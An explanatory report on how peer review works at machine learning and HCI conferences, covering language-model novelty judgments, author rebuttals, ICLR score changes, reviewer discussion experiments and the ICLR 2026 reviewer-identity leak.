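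*Old Ideas, Novel Problems* by Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) tests this instability using ICLR 2026 papers from two extremes. Papers in one group had high ratings, and most of their reviewers praised their originality while none disputed it. Papers in the other had low ratings, and most of their reviewers disputed their originality while none praised it. The researchers removed the results from each abstract and asked six language models which of two ideas was more novel. Some comparisons paired two papers by people, and others paired a highly rated paper with a model-generated idea.

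In one version of the prompt, the researchers told the model that reviewers at a top AI conference had found one idea novel and the other not. In another, they asked only which idea was novel, without mentioning reviewers. When one idea was machine-generated, the change in wording altered GPT-5.4's verdict on 55.8% of pairs. When people had written both ideas, which is closer to ordinary peer review, accuracy changed by about 7 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 21 points for Claude Opus 4.6. The 21-point shift is still large for a change that has nothing to do with the papers, especially since the papers come from opposite ends of the ratings.

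Giving models related papers improved accuracy by at most 16 points, and some models didn't benefit. One model agreed with human reviewers that an idea was novel, but after it received two papers that each contained half of the idea, it dismissed the idea as "a direct combination of existing ingredients". This argument would rule out many good papers, since researchers often make progress by combining things that others had used separately. More reasoning didn't help much either. Newer models may be more consistent, and a model that reads the full paper has more information than one that reads an abstract without results.

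Models judge novelty much better when someone has already found the right earlier paper. Liu and colleagues disguised 95 recent ICML papers as 380 new research proposals and placed each original in a set of up to 20 papers. Their tool, ClaimNov, compares proposals with earlier work one claim at a time. It caught 97% of the disguised proposals and wrongly rejected 1.5% of 400 ideas that researchers went on to pursue.

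A reviewer has to find the relevant earlier paper without being given a list of 20 that includes it. In the disputes that Liu and Zhai collected, the paper a reviewer cited was typically only the eighth closest to the submission by text similarity. When they added the cited paper to the comparison pool, two standard measures of novelty changed in about a quarter of cases. Conferences would therefore do better to have a model suggest earlier papers for reviewers to read than to ask it for a verdict on novelty.

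### The "LLM wrapper" objection

In HCI, novelty disputes often involve the term "LLM wrapper", a dismissive name for software that adds little to the large language model (LLM) inside it. Felix Navarro and colleagues interviewed authors, and nearly all of them brought up the term unprompted, always in connection with rejecting or disparaging a paper.

Participants disagreed about what "wrapper" meant. One defined it as any system that integrates a language model, which would cover every system in the study. Others defined it as a system that solves an already solved problem, or one that has no good reason to use a language model. Another described it as a boring chat interface, which authors could fix by replacing the chat window with buttons.

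Authors would have to answer these objections in different ways. If someone has already solved the problem, the reviewer can name the earlier solution and the authors can compare their system with it. If the model seems unnecessary, the authors can test a simpler method. But several participants associated the term with systems that seemed too easy to build, and authors can't answer that complaint with evidence about users. A tool that took a week to build may still help researchers learn something important about how people check an AI system's work.

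The term "LLM wrapper" appeared in two of the few sets of reviews that the researchers obtained, both times in a committee member's review. In one, the member argued for acceptance because the paper "goes beyond an LLM wrapper". In the other, the member used the label to argue successfully for rejection, and noted that the committee's discussion had largely focused on this point. Two cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that committees have based decisions partly on a term without an agreed meaning.

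An objection that names an earlier paper can still be unfair. In another of the collected reviews, an outside reviewer cited a preprint, a paper posted online before peer review, to argue that a system on the same general topic already existed. The preprint described a machine learning benchmark and had almost nothing in common with the authors' work in goals or methods. Those authors could at least check the comparison and explain what was wrong with it, but two interviewees said reviewers had judged their papers against work that wasn't public when they submitted. One of them blamed a rejection on it. Other reviewers dismissed parts of a system that didn't use a language model, saying a model could do the same thing now or soon, but authors can't compare their system with one that nobody has built.

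Interviewees had learned to present their contributions differently. Some emphasized what a system revealed about users' behavior, and others emphasized a new form of interaction or chose a subject where few people had used language models. Emphasizing users' behavior probably improves the quality of evidence the most, because it makes the findings about people the main contribution. Moving to a new subject may lower that quality, because researchers benefit from leaving earlier results unchecked.

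Seven participants thought it helped to show reviewers how much effort or complexity had gone into a system. This can backfire, as one participant was suspicious of a very complex system and wondered whether the complexity was necessary. Some authors avoided chatbot designs because reviewers assumed these designs took little work. That is unfortunate for research on oversight, because many people use AI through a chat window.

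### Filtering repetition and confirming results

Reviewers have good reasons to ask for something new. A paper that unknowingly repeats earlier work takes up their time and teaches people little. Requiring novelty also makes authors read earlier research, which can keep them from repeating its mistakes. The HCI interviewees recalled that around 2023, a system could be publishable merely because it included a language model. Keeping that standard would benefit few readers today.

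Demands for novelty discourage researchers from confirming earlier results, even though a single positive study can easily be wrong. Suppose researchers test 1,000 oversight tools, of which only 100 help people catch errors. Each study has an 80% chance of detecting a real benefit and a 5% chance of finding one that doesn't exist. The researchers will get positive results for 80 useful tools and 45 useless ones, so 36% of the positive results will be false.

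Now suppose other teams repeat all 125 positive studies with new participants. About 64 useful tools and two useless ones would pass again, so only about 3% of the results that pass twice would be false. A reviewer could accurately call all 125 repeat studies unoriginal, even though they would expose nearly all the false results. These numbers are invented, and repeating studies would matter less if most tools worked.

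Results about people using AI also go out of date. If a company replaces the model behind a chatbot, the new model may make fewer errors or more convincing ones, and people who caught the old errors may miss the new ones. Researchers who repeated the study with the new model would then be answering a new question, even if they kept the design and the tool the same. Authors could make this case under the general NeurIPS guidelines, but reviewers would have to accept that a change of model can change how people behave.

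The NeurIPS rules and the HCI interviews give some reason to think that replications are at a disadvantage, but they don't measure that disadvantage. A researcher could compare replications with other submissions at ICLR, where rejected papers are public. That comparison would miss replications that people never ran or submitted because they expected reviewers to call them unoriginal. Some researchers have proposed a separate conference track for refutations, which would help those who find that a published result is wrong but do little for those who confirm one.

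## What author rebuttals change

Before the decision, authors can answer objections to their paper's novelty or evidence. Some conferences let them add new results and rewrite the paper, while others allow only short corrections and clarifications.

### What authors can send

Among the main ML venues, ICLR gives authors the most freedom. They can post any number of comments, upload new versions of the paper, and use a tenth page for new results. ICLR's 2027 guidelines set aside two weeks for this, down from the roughly three weeks planned for 2026. CoRL, the Conference on Robot Learning, is at the other extreme. In 2026, its authors had one page, including references, to answer all their reviewers. They couldn't link to videos or code, reply to individual reviewers, or update the paper.

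| | ICLR 2027 | NeurIPS 2026 | CoRL 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What authors can send | Unlimited comments and revised papers | 10,000 characters per review, then further replies | One page in total |
| Can reviewers ask follow-up questions? | Yes | Yes | Authors can't reply |
| What reviewers can check | How the revised paper reports a new result, and whether its claims fit | Whether the result described in the reply answers the objection | Whether the clarification fits the submitted paper |

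Suppose a reviewer of the paper on the highlighting tool from earlier sections asks how often participants marked correct sentences as wrong. The authors collected these data but left them out of the paper. At ICLR, they can add the full analysis to the paper, and the reviewer can check how they counted false alarms and whether the abstract still fits the results. At NeurIPS, they can give the same numbers in a reply, but the reviewer has to trust that the published paper will include them. At CoRL, the answer has to fit on one page with the replies to the other reviewers, and a reviewer who finds it unclear can't get a second answer. Reviewers can't confirm that the study happened as described under any of these formats.

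In 2025, CoRL's *Instruction for rebuttal* said rebuttals were not for new experimental results. CoRL told reviewers not to ask for more experiments and area chairs not to penalize authors who ignored such requests. IJCAI, a general AI conference, also barred extra results and materials from authors' responses in 2026.

Limiting what rebuttals can contain saves a lot of work. Hertzmann (2020), in *Technical Paper Rebuttals Aren't Just For "Factual Errors"*, recalls that the graphics conference SIGGRAPH set no restrictions when it introduced rebuttals in about 2003. Some rebuttals were longer than the original papers and had more experiments. SIGGRAPH then limited rebuttals to factual errors, and the HCI community copied its wording for UIST in 2004 and later for CHI. But under these limits, reviewers have to judge a weakly reported study as submitted, even if the authors already have the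 missing data.

### How often ICLR reviewers change their scores

*Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) compares scores from before and after the rebuttal at ICLR 2024 and 2025. The researchers had saved the first scores when ICLR released the reviews, which gave them 73,231 pairs of scores. In 2025, reviewers kept 75% of their scores, raised 23% and lowered 1%.

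Arbuzov and colleagues analyzed the same archive and found that reviewers raised 30% of scores in 2025. The two results are consistent because Arbuzov and colleagues counted only papers that reached a decision.

| | Unchanged | Raised | Lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2024, all papers | 81% | 17% | 1% |
| ICLR 2024, decided papers only | 77% | 21.5% | 1.4% |
| ICLR 2025, all papers | 75% | 23% | 1% |
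| ICLR 2025, decided papers only | 69% | 30% | 1.5% |

Authors withdrew about a quarter of the papers reviewed for ICLR 2025, including 56% of the lowest-scoring tenth. Many presumably saw little point in arguing, and reviewers had little reason to return to a withdrawn paper. About 11,700 of the 2025 scores, calculated by subtraction, belonged to papers that never reached a decision, and reviewers raised only about 3% of them. The 30% figure is therefore more useful to authors who plan to wait for a decision, although it also leaves out people who gave up because their rebuttal was going badly.

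Score changes affect acceptance only if they change how papers rank against each other. Kargaran and colleagues found that nearly 20% of the papers in the top 30% before the rebuttal dropped out of it afterward. ICLR accepts about 30% of submissions, so they estimate that rebuttals influence roughly one in five of the top papers. The share that dropped out of the top 50% was about half as large, which suggests that rebuttals matter less at conferences that accept a higher proportion of papers.

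The most common score change was from 5 to 6, which crosses the acceptance threshold. In 2025, ICLR accepted 8% of the papers whose average score stayed the same and 56% of those whose average rose, so persuading a reviewer is often not enough to get a paper accepted.

In 2025, authors replied to 73% of reviews, while reviewers took part in the discussion of 51%. Reviewers took part in 87% of the cases where they raised their score and 39% of the cases where they kept it. Talking to authors may make reviewers more willing to change their minds, or reviewers who have already changed their minds may be more likely to write back.

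### Which scores go up

Kargaran and colleagues also had a language model label authors' rebuttal strategies in a sample of 4,000 papers. They tested how well these labels and the original scores predicted score changes. A reviewer's own first score was the strongest predictor, followed by the average score from the other reviewers. Reviewers were more likely to raise a low score, particularly when the other reviewers had rated the paper highly.

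Clarifications backed by evidence were associated with higher scores, and vague defenses were associated with unchanged scores. Both associations were much weaker than that of the reviewer's first score. When the model predicted score increases, evidence-backed clarification had less than a quarter of the first score's weight. The estimates for individual strategies also varied considerably between runs of the analysis.

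In *Rebuttals Move Peer-Review Scores, but Initial-Review Structure Bounds the Movement*, Louis, Vanleke and colleagues (2026) tested whether the text of a first review could predict a later score change. They removed the scores from ICLR 2024 and 2025 reviews and had a language model guess each score from the text. Reviewers later raised their scores in 31.9% of cases where the guess was higher than the actual score, compared with 8.3% where it was lower.

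A reviewer who writes a fairly positive review but gives a low score may already be close to changing their mind, while one who gives a generous score despite serious criticism has less reason to raise it. Part of the difference may come from the scores, because low scores have more room to rise and a guess at the score is more likely to be above a low score than a high one.

Louis and colleagues then measured how much the exchange with the authors improved predictions. They report the result as an AUC (area under the curve). Given one random review whose score moved and another whose score didn't, the AUC is the chance that the model ranks the first as more likely to move. Random guessing would give 0.5, and perfect predictions would give 1.

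Across 6,705 reviews with a rebuttal discussion, a model using information from the initial reviews had an AUC of 0.747. Adding the exchange between authors and reviewers raised it to 0.804. In 1,000 pairs of reviews with different outcomes, the model would rank about 747 correctly without the exchange and about 804 with it. Most of the predictive information was therefore available before the authors replied.

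An AUC measures prediction, so the small improvement doesn't mean that rebuttals cause only a small share of the changes. If authors write excellent replies whenever the initial reviews look promising, those reviews will predict score increases that the replies caused. The improvement could also overstate the authors' influence, because the exchange includes what reviewers wrote back, and a reviewer who says that a concern remains will probably leave the score unchanged.

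The researchers had one language model draw up 44 features of these exchanges and another check them without access to the outcomes. Of these, 23 were still associated with score changes when the researchers used a different model, tested a different year, and corrected for the number of features tested. Most of the 23 described ways in which rebuttals fail.

This makes sense if a reviewer has several objections. Failing to answer an important one can be enough to keep the score unchanged, but answering it well removes only one reason for the low score. The reviewer may still doubt that the paper is new, or may never read the reply. Failed rebuttals are therefore easier to predict than successful ones.

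### Why rebuttals seemed to matter less at CHI

CHI used short written rebuttals before it introduced its current revision period. In *The effect of rebuttals*, McGrenere and Cockburn, who chaired CHI 2020, looked at that year's review scores. After the rebuttals, 169 accepted papers rose from below a safe score to above it, but only eight of them had started below 3.0 on the five-point scale. The chairs questioned whether the 1.7 million words of rebuttals were worth the effort.

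*Rebutting Rebuttals*, an analysis in *Communications of the ACM*, tries to count the CHI papers that were accepted because of a rebuttal. In 2020, CHI accepted 760 of 3,125 submissions, and the average score of 574 of them had risen by at least 0.1 points. The analysis excludes papers with a favorable late review, papers on which any reviewer lowered a score, and papers whose reviewers only moved closer to the average. Of the remaining 344, 229 would probably have been accepted anyway, judging by their original scores. The other 115, or 3.7% of submissions, were probably accepted because of the rebuttal, new reviews or the discussion. The figure for 2021 was 3.6%.

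This count could be too high or too low. It includes papers that benefited more from the discussion than from the rebuttal. But when a rebuttal convinces the harshest reviewer, that reviewer's score usually moves toward the average, so the analysis probably excludes some successful rebuttals.

The gap between CHI and ICLR also looks larger than it is because the percentages have different denominators. At CHI 2020, 115 papers were 3.7% of submissions but 15% of accepted papers. At ICLR, a fifth of the top 30% is about 6% of submissions. The 169 papers that McGrenere and Cockburn counted were 22% of CHI's acceptances, close to the one in five at ICLR. Rebuttals rarely changed the outcome of a CHI submission, but they may have decided a sizable minority of acceptances.

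These figures still measure different things. The ICLR estimate counts every paper that lost its place in the ranking, while the 3.7% leaves out papers that had a good chance of acceptance from the start. ICLR's rules probably matter too. Its authors can run an experiment, put it in the paper and discuss it with the reviewer for days, while CHI authors could send only a short reply. ICLR reviewers also know the public will see whether they answered.

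Conferences on language processing show how much these patterns can vary. At ACL 2018, reviewers changed 13% of their scores, about half of them downward. *Does My Rebuttal Matter?* (Gao, Eger and colleagues, 2019) found that author responses there had a statistically significant but marginal influence, mainly on borderline papers. *From peer review nuances to best practices* (Lu, 2026) reports that 29.7% of EMNLP 2025 reviews had a different overall score after the rebuttal. Most of those changes were only half a point, but two thirds of the half-point changes crossed a boundary that could affect the recommendation.

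Estimates of how many decisions rebuttals changed depend heavily on the method. *Rebutting Rebuttals* suggests that perhaps 1% of ACL 2018 submissions were accepted because of an effective rebuttal. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023) cites a 2022 analysis by Dershowitz and Verma, in which rebuttals probably affected the acceptance of 6.6% of papers at the same conference.

### Whether the rebuttal causes the change

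Better papers may get both better rebuttals and higher scores, even if reviewers ignore the rebuttals. Suppose 100 strong papers and 100 weak papers start with the same score, and 80 of the strong papers and 20 of the weak ones have thorough rebuttals. Reviewers don't read any rebuttals, but after rereading the papers they raise the scores of 40% of the strong papers and 10% of the weak ones. On average, scores would rise for 34 of the 100 papers with thorough rebuttals and 16 of the 100 without them.

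Scores go up for 34 of the 100 papers with thorough replies (32 strong papers and two weak ones) and for 16 of the other 100. Thorough replies appear to double the chance of a higher score even though they had no effect. Comparing papers with the same first-round score doesn't solve the problem because papers of very different quality often get the same score, as the noise estimates showed.

Some score changes have causes other than rebuttals. Kargaran and colleagues found that ICLR reviewers made many changes, mostly increases, within an hour of the reviews' release. Few authors could have written a serious reply by then, but reviewers could already see each other's scores. At ACL 2018, reviewers changed 8% of their scores on papers without a rebuttal. Those papers had lower scores on average, so they aren't a fair control group. But *Rebutting Rebuttals* compared papers within the same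 range of initial scores and found no significant difference between those with and without a rebuttal.

The large changes in ICLR's rankings don't prove that rebuttals worked, because much of the change could occur even if score changes had nothing to do with what each paper's authors wrote. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated score changes for decided papers using only the first-round scores. They drew each review's final score from real reviews that had started with the same score and differed from the other reviewers' scores by a similar amount. In 2025, the simulation replaced 21% of the papers in the top 32%, compared with 26% in the real data.

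The direction of causation is also unclear. ICLR accepted 53% of the 2025 papers whose one unusually low score went up, and 19% of those whose low score did not change. The higher score may have persuaded the area chair to accept the paper, or the reviewer may have raised the score because they expected the paper to be accepted. Kargaran and colleagues therefore describe their results only as correlations.

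*How Effective is Your Rebuttal?* builds a causal model of ICLR discussions. It treats qualities of the reviews and rebuttals, such as clarity and directness, as hidden variables, and uses reviewers' subscores to help identify them. The paper proves when such data can recover the hidden variables, and its fitted model suggests that different rebuttal strategies affect different review criteria. This gives researchers specific effects to test. But the conclusions depend on the model's assumptions, and a proof can't show that these hold for real reviewers. For example, a strong research team may write clearer replies and also have a better paper, and the analysis has to separate the effects of the two without an experiment.

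*AgentReview* (2024) simulated peer review with language models as the reviewers, authors and area chairs, and found that removing the rebuttal and the discussion that followed barely changed the decisions. One proposed explanation is that reviewers stick to their first impressions. Another is that rebuttals improve every paper, which leaves the ranking much the same. However, simulated reviewers are a proxy for real ones, and their attachment to a first score may come from the language model.

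After reviewers' identities leaked, ICLR 2026 reversed reviewers' score changes and asked new area chairs to judge how the discussion would have turned out. The relationship between reviewers' opinions and acceptance was similar to earlier years. This suggests that area chairs can decide without updated scores, although these area chairs could still read the rebuttals posted before ICLR froze the discussion.

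A conference could measure how rebuttals affect scores by randomly assigning reviewers of similar papers to two groups. The first group would reconsider their scores before seeing the authors' reply, while the second would see the reply first. If the second group raised more scores, the reply would be the likely reason. The first group could then read the reply and update their scores again, so no author would lose the chance to respond.

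### New evidence about people in two weeks

Suppose a reviewer tells the team behind the highlighting tool that its study needs a comparison group. The team has to get any ethics approval it needs, recruit the roughly 700 people calculated earlier, run the study, analyze the answers, and leave reviewers time to read the result. At ICLR 2025, reviewers were less likely to raise their scores when authors first replied close to the deadline, so the team may have only about ten days for all of this.

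Researchers can sometimes collect new data in time for a rebuttal. If the ethics board has already approved a flexible design and the tool works in a browser, they may be able to recruit hundreds of people online within days. This is much harder if the study needs new ethics approval, has to recruit doctors, or tests whether people become less careful after a month of use.

Authors usually have time during the rebuttal period for more model runs or simulated readers. So when reviewers ask for more evidence, authors will probably add another automatic test, even if the paper's main weakness is its evidence about people. This is an inference from the rebuttal schedule. No published figures seem to show how often ICLR reviewers ask for a user study or how often authors manage to run one, although researchers could count both in ICLR's public discussions.

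The usual complaints at ICLR also favor automatic tests. In Kargaran and colleagues' sample, reviewers most often criticized experiments for weak or missing baselines, too few datasets, missing ablations (tests that remove one part of a system), and poor reproducibility. Authors can often address all of these by running more code. But most ICLR papers make no claims about people, so the sample doesn't show what reviewers ask of those that do.

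ICLR's rules could discourage a new user study even when authors have time for one. Its 2026 guide lets reviewers request additional experiments, but these should be "limited in scope" and validate results already in the paper. A comparison group for an existing study may qualify. Adding a first user study to a paper that tested only a model could count as a substantial change, which reviewers may ignore. This protects authors from unreasonable demands, but it also means that a paper submitted without evidence about people will probably still lack it when ICLR decides whether to accept it.

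Evidence that authors gather under pressure also needs careful reading. Suppose a tool has no real benefit, and its authors try five independent automatic tests, each with a 5% chance of showing a significant improvement by luck. The chance that at least one of them does is

$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 0.23$$

If authors run several tests in response to a reviewer's objection and report only the most favorable one, it looks like a direct answer. They can also run a rushed study with 20 colleagues and leave it out if the results are disappointing. Reviewers can reduce this risk by asking authors to list every test they ran during the discussion, including those that didn't work.

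Reviewers can also ask for things that authors can finish in two weeks. Authors could report how many participants they had and how they recruited them, count the false alarms in their existing data, or calculate the smallest improvement their study could have detected. If the study has no comparison group, they can drop the claim that readers catch more errors with the tool and claim only that the tool marks doubtful sentences accurately, provided they have tested that. At ICLR, they can change the abstract and conclusions before the decision, so the reviewer can see the narrower claim in the paper. At NeurIPS or CoRL, the reviewer would have to accept a promise to make those changes later.

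## What discussion among reviewers changes

Once the authors have replied, the reviewers compare their views of the paper. Some learn something, for example that a colleague has found an error in the statistics, or that the comparison group they thought was missing is described in an appendix. Reviewers also tend to move toward each other's scores, whether or not they have learned anything. Both effects make the final scores look more consistent, but only learning helps a conference choose better papers.

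Suppose a conference has room for one of three papers. If a hundred reviewers read all three, paper A would have the highest average score. But each paper gets only three reviewers, and by bad luck they prefer B. During the discussion, the reviewers who gave each paper its highest and lowest scores move toward the middle.

| Paper | Average from 100 reviewers | First scores | Average | Scores after discussion | Average |
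|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2, 5, 8 | 5 | 4, 5, 6 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 4, 6, 8 | 6 | 5, 6, 7 | 6 |
| C | 4 | 1, 4, 7 | 4 | 3, 4, 5 | 4 |

Each paper's reviewers now agree to within two points, but the conference still accepts the wrong paper. Suppose instead that the reviewer who gave A a 2 had misread a table, and raises the score to 8 after a colleague points out the mistake. If nobody else changes a score, A's average rises to 7 and the conference accepts the best paper. The gap between A's reviewers also shrinks, from six points to three. So we can't tell from closer scores alone whether the reviewers learned anything.

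### Where scores converge at ICLR

Kargaran and colleagues measured disagreement at ICLR by averaging the differences between the scores of every pair of reviewers on a paper. In 2025 the average difference fell 9% between the release of the reviews and the decision, from 1.46 points to 1.33 on a scale from 1 to 10. In 2024 it fell 10%. Reviewers read the authors' replies and each other's reviews during the same weeks, so these figures combine the effects of both.

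Disagreement fell much more for the papers that did best. The table lists the results by outcome, starting with the few papers that ICLR chose for talks ("orals").

| Outcome | Drop in disagreement, 2024 | Drop in disagreement, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Oral | 41% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 29% | 26% |
| Poster | 17% | 16% |
| Rejected | 7% | 6% |
| Withdrawn | 2% | 1% |

Kargaran and colleagues suggest that reviewers influence each other more on strong papers. Selection may explain part of why scores converged more on papers chosen for oral presentation, because ICLR chose them after the scores had changed. These papers had an average score of 7.74, which is hard to reach unless nearly every reviewer gives at least an 8. If a skeptical reviewer kept a low score on a promising paper, the paper was less likely to become an oral, and the remaining disagreement was counted in another category. The study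 also had no control group of reviewers who never saw their colleagues' scores, so the researchers don't claim to know why scores converged.

A different measure makes the change look much larger. Arbuzov and colleagues found that the correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33 in 2025, among papers that authors didn't withdraw. This correlation is the variance between papers divided by the total variance, which also includes the variance among reviews of the same paper:

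$$\text{before: } \frac{0.37}{0.37+2.12} \approx 0.15 \qquad\qquad \text{after: } \frac{0.90}{0.90+1.81} \approx 0.33$$

The variance among reviews of one paper fell from 2.12 to 1.81. That alone would have raised the correlation only to 0.17. Most of the increase in correlation came from the variance between papers, which more than doubled. Reviewers raised many low scores on papers that their colleagues liked and left most scores on weaker papers unchanged, which widened the gap between the two groups' scores. On papers that ICLR later accepted, reviewers raised 6,658 scores and lowered 103. On rejected papers, they raised 3,690 and lowered 416.

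### The lone low review

Often every reviewer but one likes a paper. Arbuzov and colleagues counted a review as a lone low review if its score was at least two points below each of the others, and the others were within two points of each other. With scores of 3, 6, 6 and 6, the 3 would qualify. About three in ten papers that authors didn't withdraw had such a review.

In 2025, the reviewer who gave the low score raised it on 49% of these papers. ICLR accepted 53% of the papers whose low score went up and 19% of the rest. The results for 2024 were similar, except that only 40% of these reviewers raised their scores.

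The higher score may well have helped some of these papers, but the comparison can't show how many. If area chairs had ignored every changed score and judged only whether the authors had answered the low reviewer's objection, reviewers would still have tended to raise their scores on the papers that area chairs accepted, because both were responding to the same good answers. There would be a large gap in acceptance even though no score had influenced a decision. A paper's other reviewers may also have become more positive at the same time.

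A lone low review seems to hurt a paper's chances less than you would expect from how much it lowers the average score. ICLR accepted 35% of the 2025 papers with a lone low review, compared with 29% of papers with the same first-round average but without one.

In 2025, reviewers who scored a paper more than 2.5 points below the average of its other reviews raised their score 51% of the time, while those who scored it at least 2.5 points above the average lowered theirs only 5% of the time. Critics may yield to social pressure more easily than supporters do. But authors argue only in favor of their papers, so reviewers who honestly change their minds will also mostly raise their scores.

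An earlier experiment by Teplitskiy and colleagues gives some support to the second explanation. They showed reviewers fake scores from nonexistent colleagues, and the reviewers changed their own scores 47% of the time. *A randomized controlled trial on anonymizing reviewers to each other* (Rastogi, Song and colleagues, 2024) reports that reviewers lowered 64% of the scores that had started high and raised only 24% of those that had started low. Reviewers therefore don't always raise their scores when they see what others think, and the rise at ICLR is probably due in part to the authors' replies or the conference's own habits.

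### Replaying score changes without new information

Arbuzov and colleagues also used their simulation of score changes, mentioned in the previous section, to find out what happens to the list of accepted papers when reviewers learn nothing new. They fitted their model of paper quality and review noise to 8,541 papers from 2025 that had reached a decision, and then took these steps:

1. They created 40,000 imaginary papers of known quality and gave them first-round scores as noisy as the real ones.
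2. They accepted the 32% of papers with the highest averages.
3. For each score, they looked up real reviews that had started with the same score and were about as far above or below the paper's other reviews. They picked one of these at random and copied its final score.
4. They ranked the papers by their new averages and again accepted the top 32%.

The imaginary reviewers therefore raised and lowered their scores about as often as real ones, and in similar situations. But the changes depended only on the first-round scores and chance, so they added no information about which papers were good. As before, a paper "belongs" on the accepted list if its quality is in the top 32%.

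| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two reviews, simulated | 0.17 to 0.27 | 0.15 to 0.26 |
| Correlation between two reviews, real scores | 0.17 to 0.33 | 0.15 to 0.33 |
| Accepted papers that belong | 62.8% to 59.6% | 61.3% to 57.7% |
| Share of the list in the lower half by quality | 18.3% to 21.4% | 19.6% to 23.1% |
| Papers pushed off the list that belonged | 49.2% | 49.5% |
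| Papers brought onto the list that belonged | 32.1% | 32.5% |

After discussion, reviewers agreed more, but the list of papers got worse. In 2025, the score changes would replace about 211 papers on a list of 1,000. Roughly 104 of the papers removed would have belonged on the list, compared with 69 of their replacements. The replacements were no better than papers drawn at random from the whole pool, 32% of which belong on the list by definition.

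In the simulation, discussion makes the ranking of papers less accurate because chance determines which reviewers change their scores. Suppose two papers both have scores of 3, 6, 6 and 6, for an average of 5.25. The low reviewer of the first paper changes the 3 to a 6, raising its average to 6, while the low reviewer of the second doesn't change the score. The first paper is no better than before, but it now ranks above a third paper with steady scores of 5, 6, 6 and 6, which average 5.75. The changes also remove some low scores that were correct.

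The simulation's main limit is that it leaves out anything reviewers learned. A real reviewer may raise a score because the authors pointed to an analysis the reviewer had missed, which should improve the list of accepted papers. The simulation shows how much the selection would worsen if scores moved closer together and nothing else changed. Real discussions could do less harm or even improve the selection, depending on how much reviewers learn from them.

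The simulated changes produced about three fifths of the real increase in agreement. The simulation drew each score change separately, so the rest may come from reviewers of the same paper changing their scores together. They could do this because they learned from the same good reply, because they copied each other, or because they followed an area chair's request for consensus.

### Whether agreement carries over to another committee

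In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, two committees discussed the same papers separately, and discussion hardly brought their scores closer together. The correlation between the committees' average scores was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after. If discussion brings reviewers closer to a paper's real merits, the two committees should also have moved closer to each other.

This is much less agreement than final scores within one committee would suggest. Final scores at ICLR 2025 had a review noise of 1.34. If they were independent opinions, the averages from two panels of four reviewers would have a correlation of

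$$\frac{4}{4+1.34} \approx 0.75$$

The comparison is rough because the two conferences differ, but it suggests that much of the agreement in final scores is specific to the group of reviewers that reached it. Beygelzimer and colleagues also report 24 papers on which the two committees, each unanimous, reached opposite decisions. An author who saw only one set of reviews would have had no sign that the decision was in doubt.

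Reviewers may have learned from discussion even though the correlation barely changed. Some authors replied to only one committee, which may have pushed the two sets of final scores apart. Learning can also make committees disagree. If one committee discovers during its discussion that a proof is wrong and the other never notices, the first committee's score falls and the correlation drops.

Studies outside machine learning have found similar results. When separate groups discuss the same grant proposals, members of each group agree more afterward, but the groups don't agree more with each other and sometimes agree less. In one study of 65 medical proposals, which Arbuzov and colleagues cite, two panels agreed with each other equally well whether they discussed the proposals or simply averaged their members' scores. Discussion may also change fewer funding decisions than people expect. *Grant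 reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that it changes whether a proposal is funded in only 10% to 13% of cases.

### Who speaks first, and who is senior

One possible reason for agreement within a group is herding, in which people follow whoever speaks first instead of relying on what they know. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues tested this at ICML 2020 in *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions* (2023). They chose 1,544 papers that seemed borderline and whose reviewers had given different scores, and randomly divided them into two groups. In one group, the program chairs asked the most positive reviewer to open the discussion and later asked the most negative reviewer to join in; in the other, they reversed the order. The chairs invited both reviewers in each group, so the same kinds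 of people took part and only the order differed. Neither the reviewers nor the area chairs knew about the experiment.

Reviewers could ignore the requests, but enough complied that the most positive reviewer opened 53% of the discussions in the first group and 9% in the second. If reviewers followed the first speaker, ICML should have accepted more papers from the first group. It accepted 21% of them, compared with 25% of the second group, a difference that could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval ran from 8 percentage points lower to 1 point higher for the first group, so a herding effect large enough to matter is unlikely.

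Scores still converged, by about the same amount in both groups. Reviewers who opened a discussion moved toward the average of the first scores, others moved the opposite way, and the overall average hardly changed. The trial therefore rules out one explanation for convergence but not others. Every reviewer could read all the reviews before anyone posted a comment, so the trial couldn't test how much seeing those reviews influenced them.

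In a newer trial, Rastogi and colleagues tested whether reviewers give more weight to senior colleagues. At the 2022 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), they randomly assigned papers and reviewers to discussions in which reviewers could or couldn't see each other's names. They counted professors and professional researchers as senior, and graduate students and postdocs as junior. For each paper with both kinds of reviewer, they checked which reviewer's initial score was closest to the decision. A senior reviewer's score was closest for 50% of papers when names were visible and 40% when they were hidden. A junior reviewer's score was closest for 25% and 29%, respectively, and the remaining papers were ties between senior and junior reviewers.

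Seniority therefore seems to have some influence, although the evidence is modest. The result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04) and came from one of several comparisons in the study. Senior reviewers may also deserve more weight if they know more. Hiding names didn't make the comments less polite, as rated by a language model.

Many reviewers never join the discussion. In the UAI trial, reviewers posted a comment after their initial review in about 35% of cases. At NeurIPS 2016 the figure was 30%. In the ICML trial, 97% of papers had some discussion, but the program chairs had sent reviewers personal requests and reminders.

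### The ICLR 2026 leak

ICLR had to make its 2026 decisions after cutting the discussion short. According to *Who Pays for Open Review?* (2026), a flaw in OpenReview's API exposed the links between papers, authors and reviewers at several conferences in November 2025. Someone used it to collect and release the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs for many ICLR submissions. ICLR soon received reports of attempted collusion, threats and harassment, and some reviewers felt pressured to change their scores.

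The flaw had existed since the start of the rebuttal period, three weeks before the data were collected, so the program chairs couldn't be sure which score changes were honest. They reset every score to its pre-rebuttal value, froze the discussion, and assigned a new area chair to each paper. They asked the new area chairs to read the existing exchanges and infer how the discussion would have ended, and gave them considerably more time. ICLR also banned members of its community who took part in the abuse and rejected their submissions.

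Afterward, the chairs found that the relationship between reviewers' opinions and acceptance was "similar" to that in previous years, and concluded that the approach had worked. Their retrospective gives no figures for this comparison, but it does suggest that the new area chairs weren't unusually lenient or strict and didn't ignore the reviewers.

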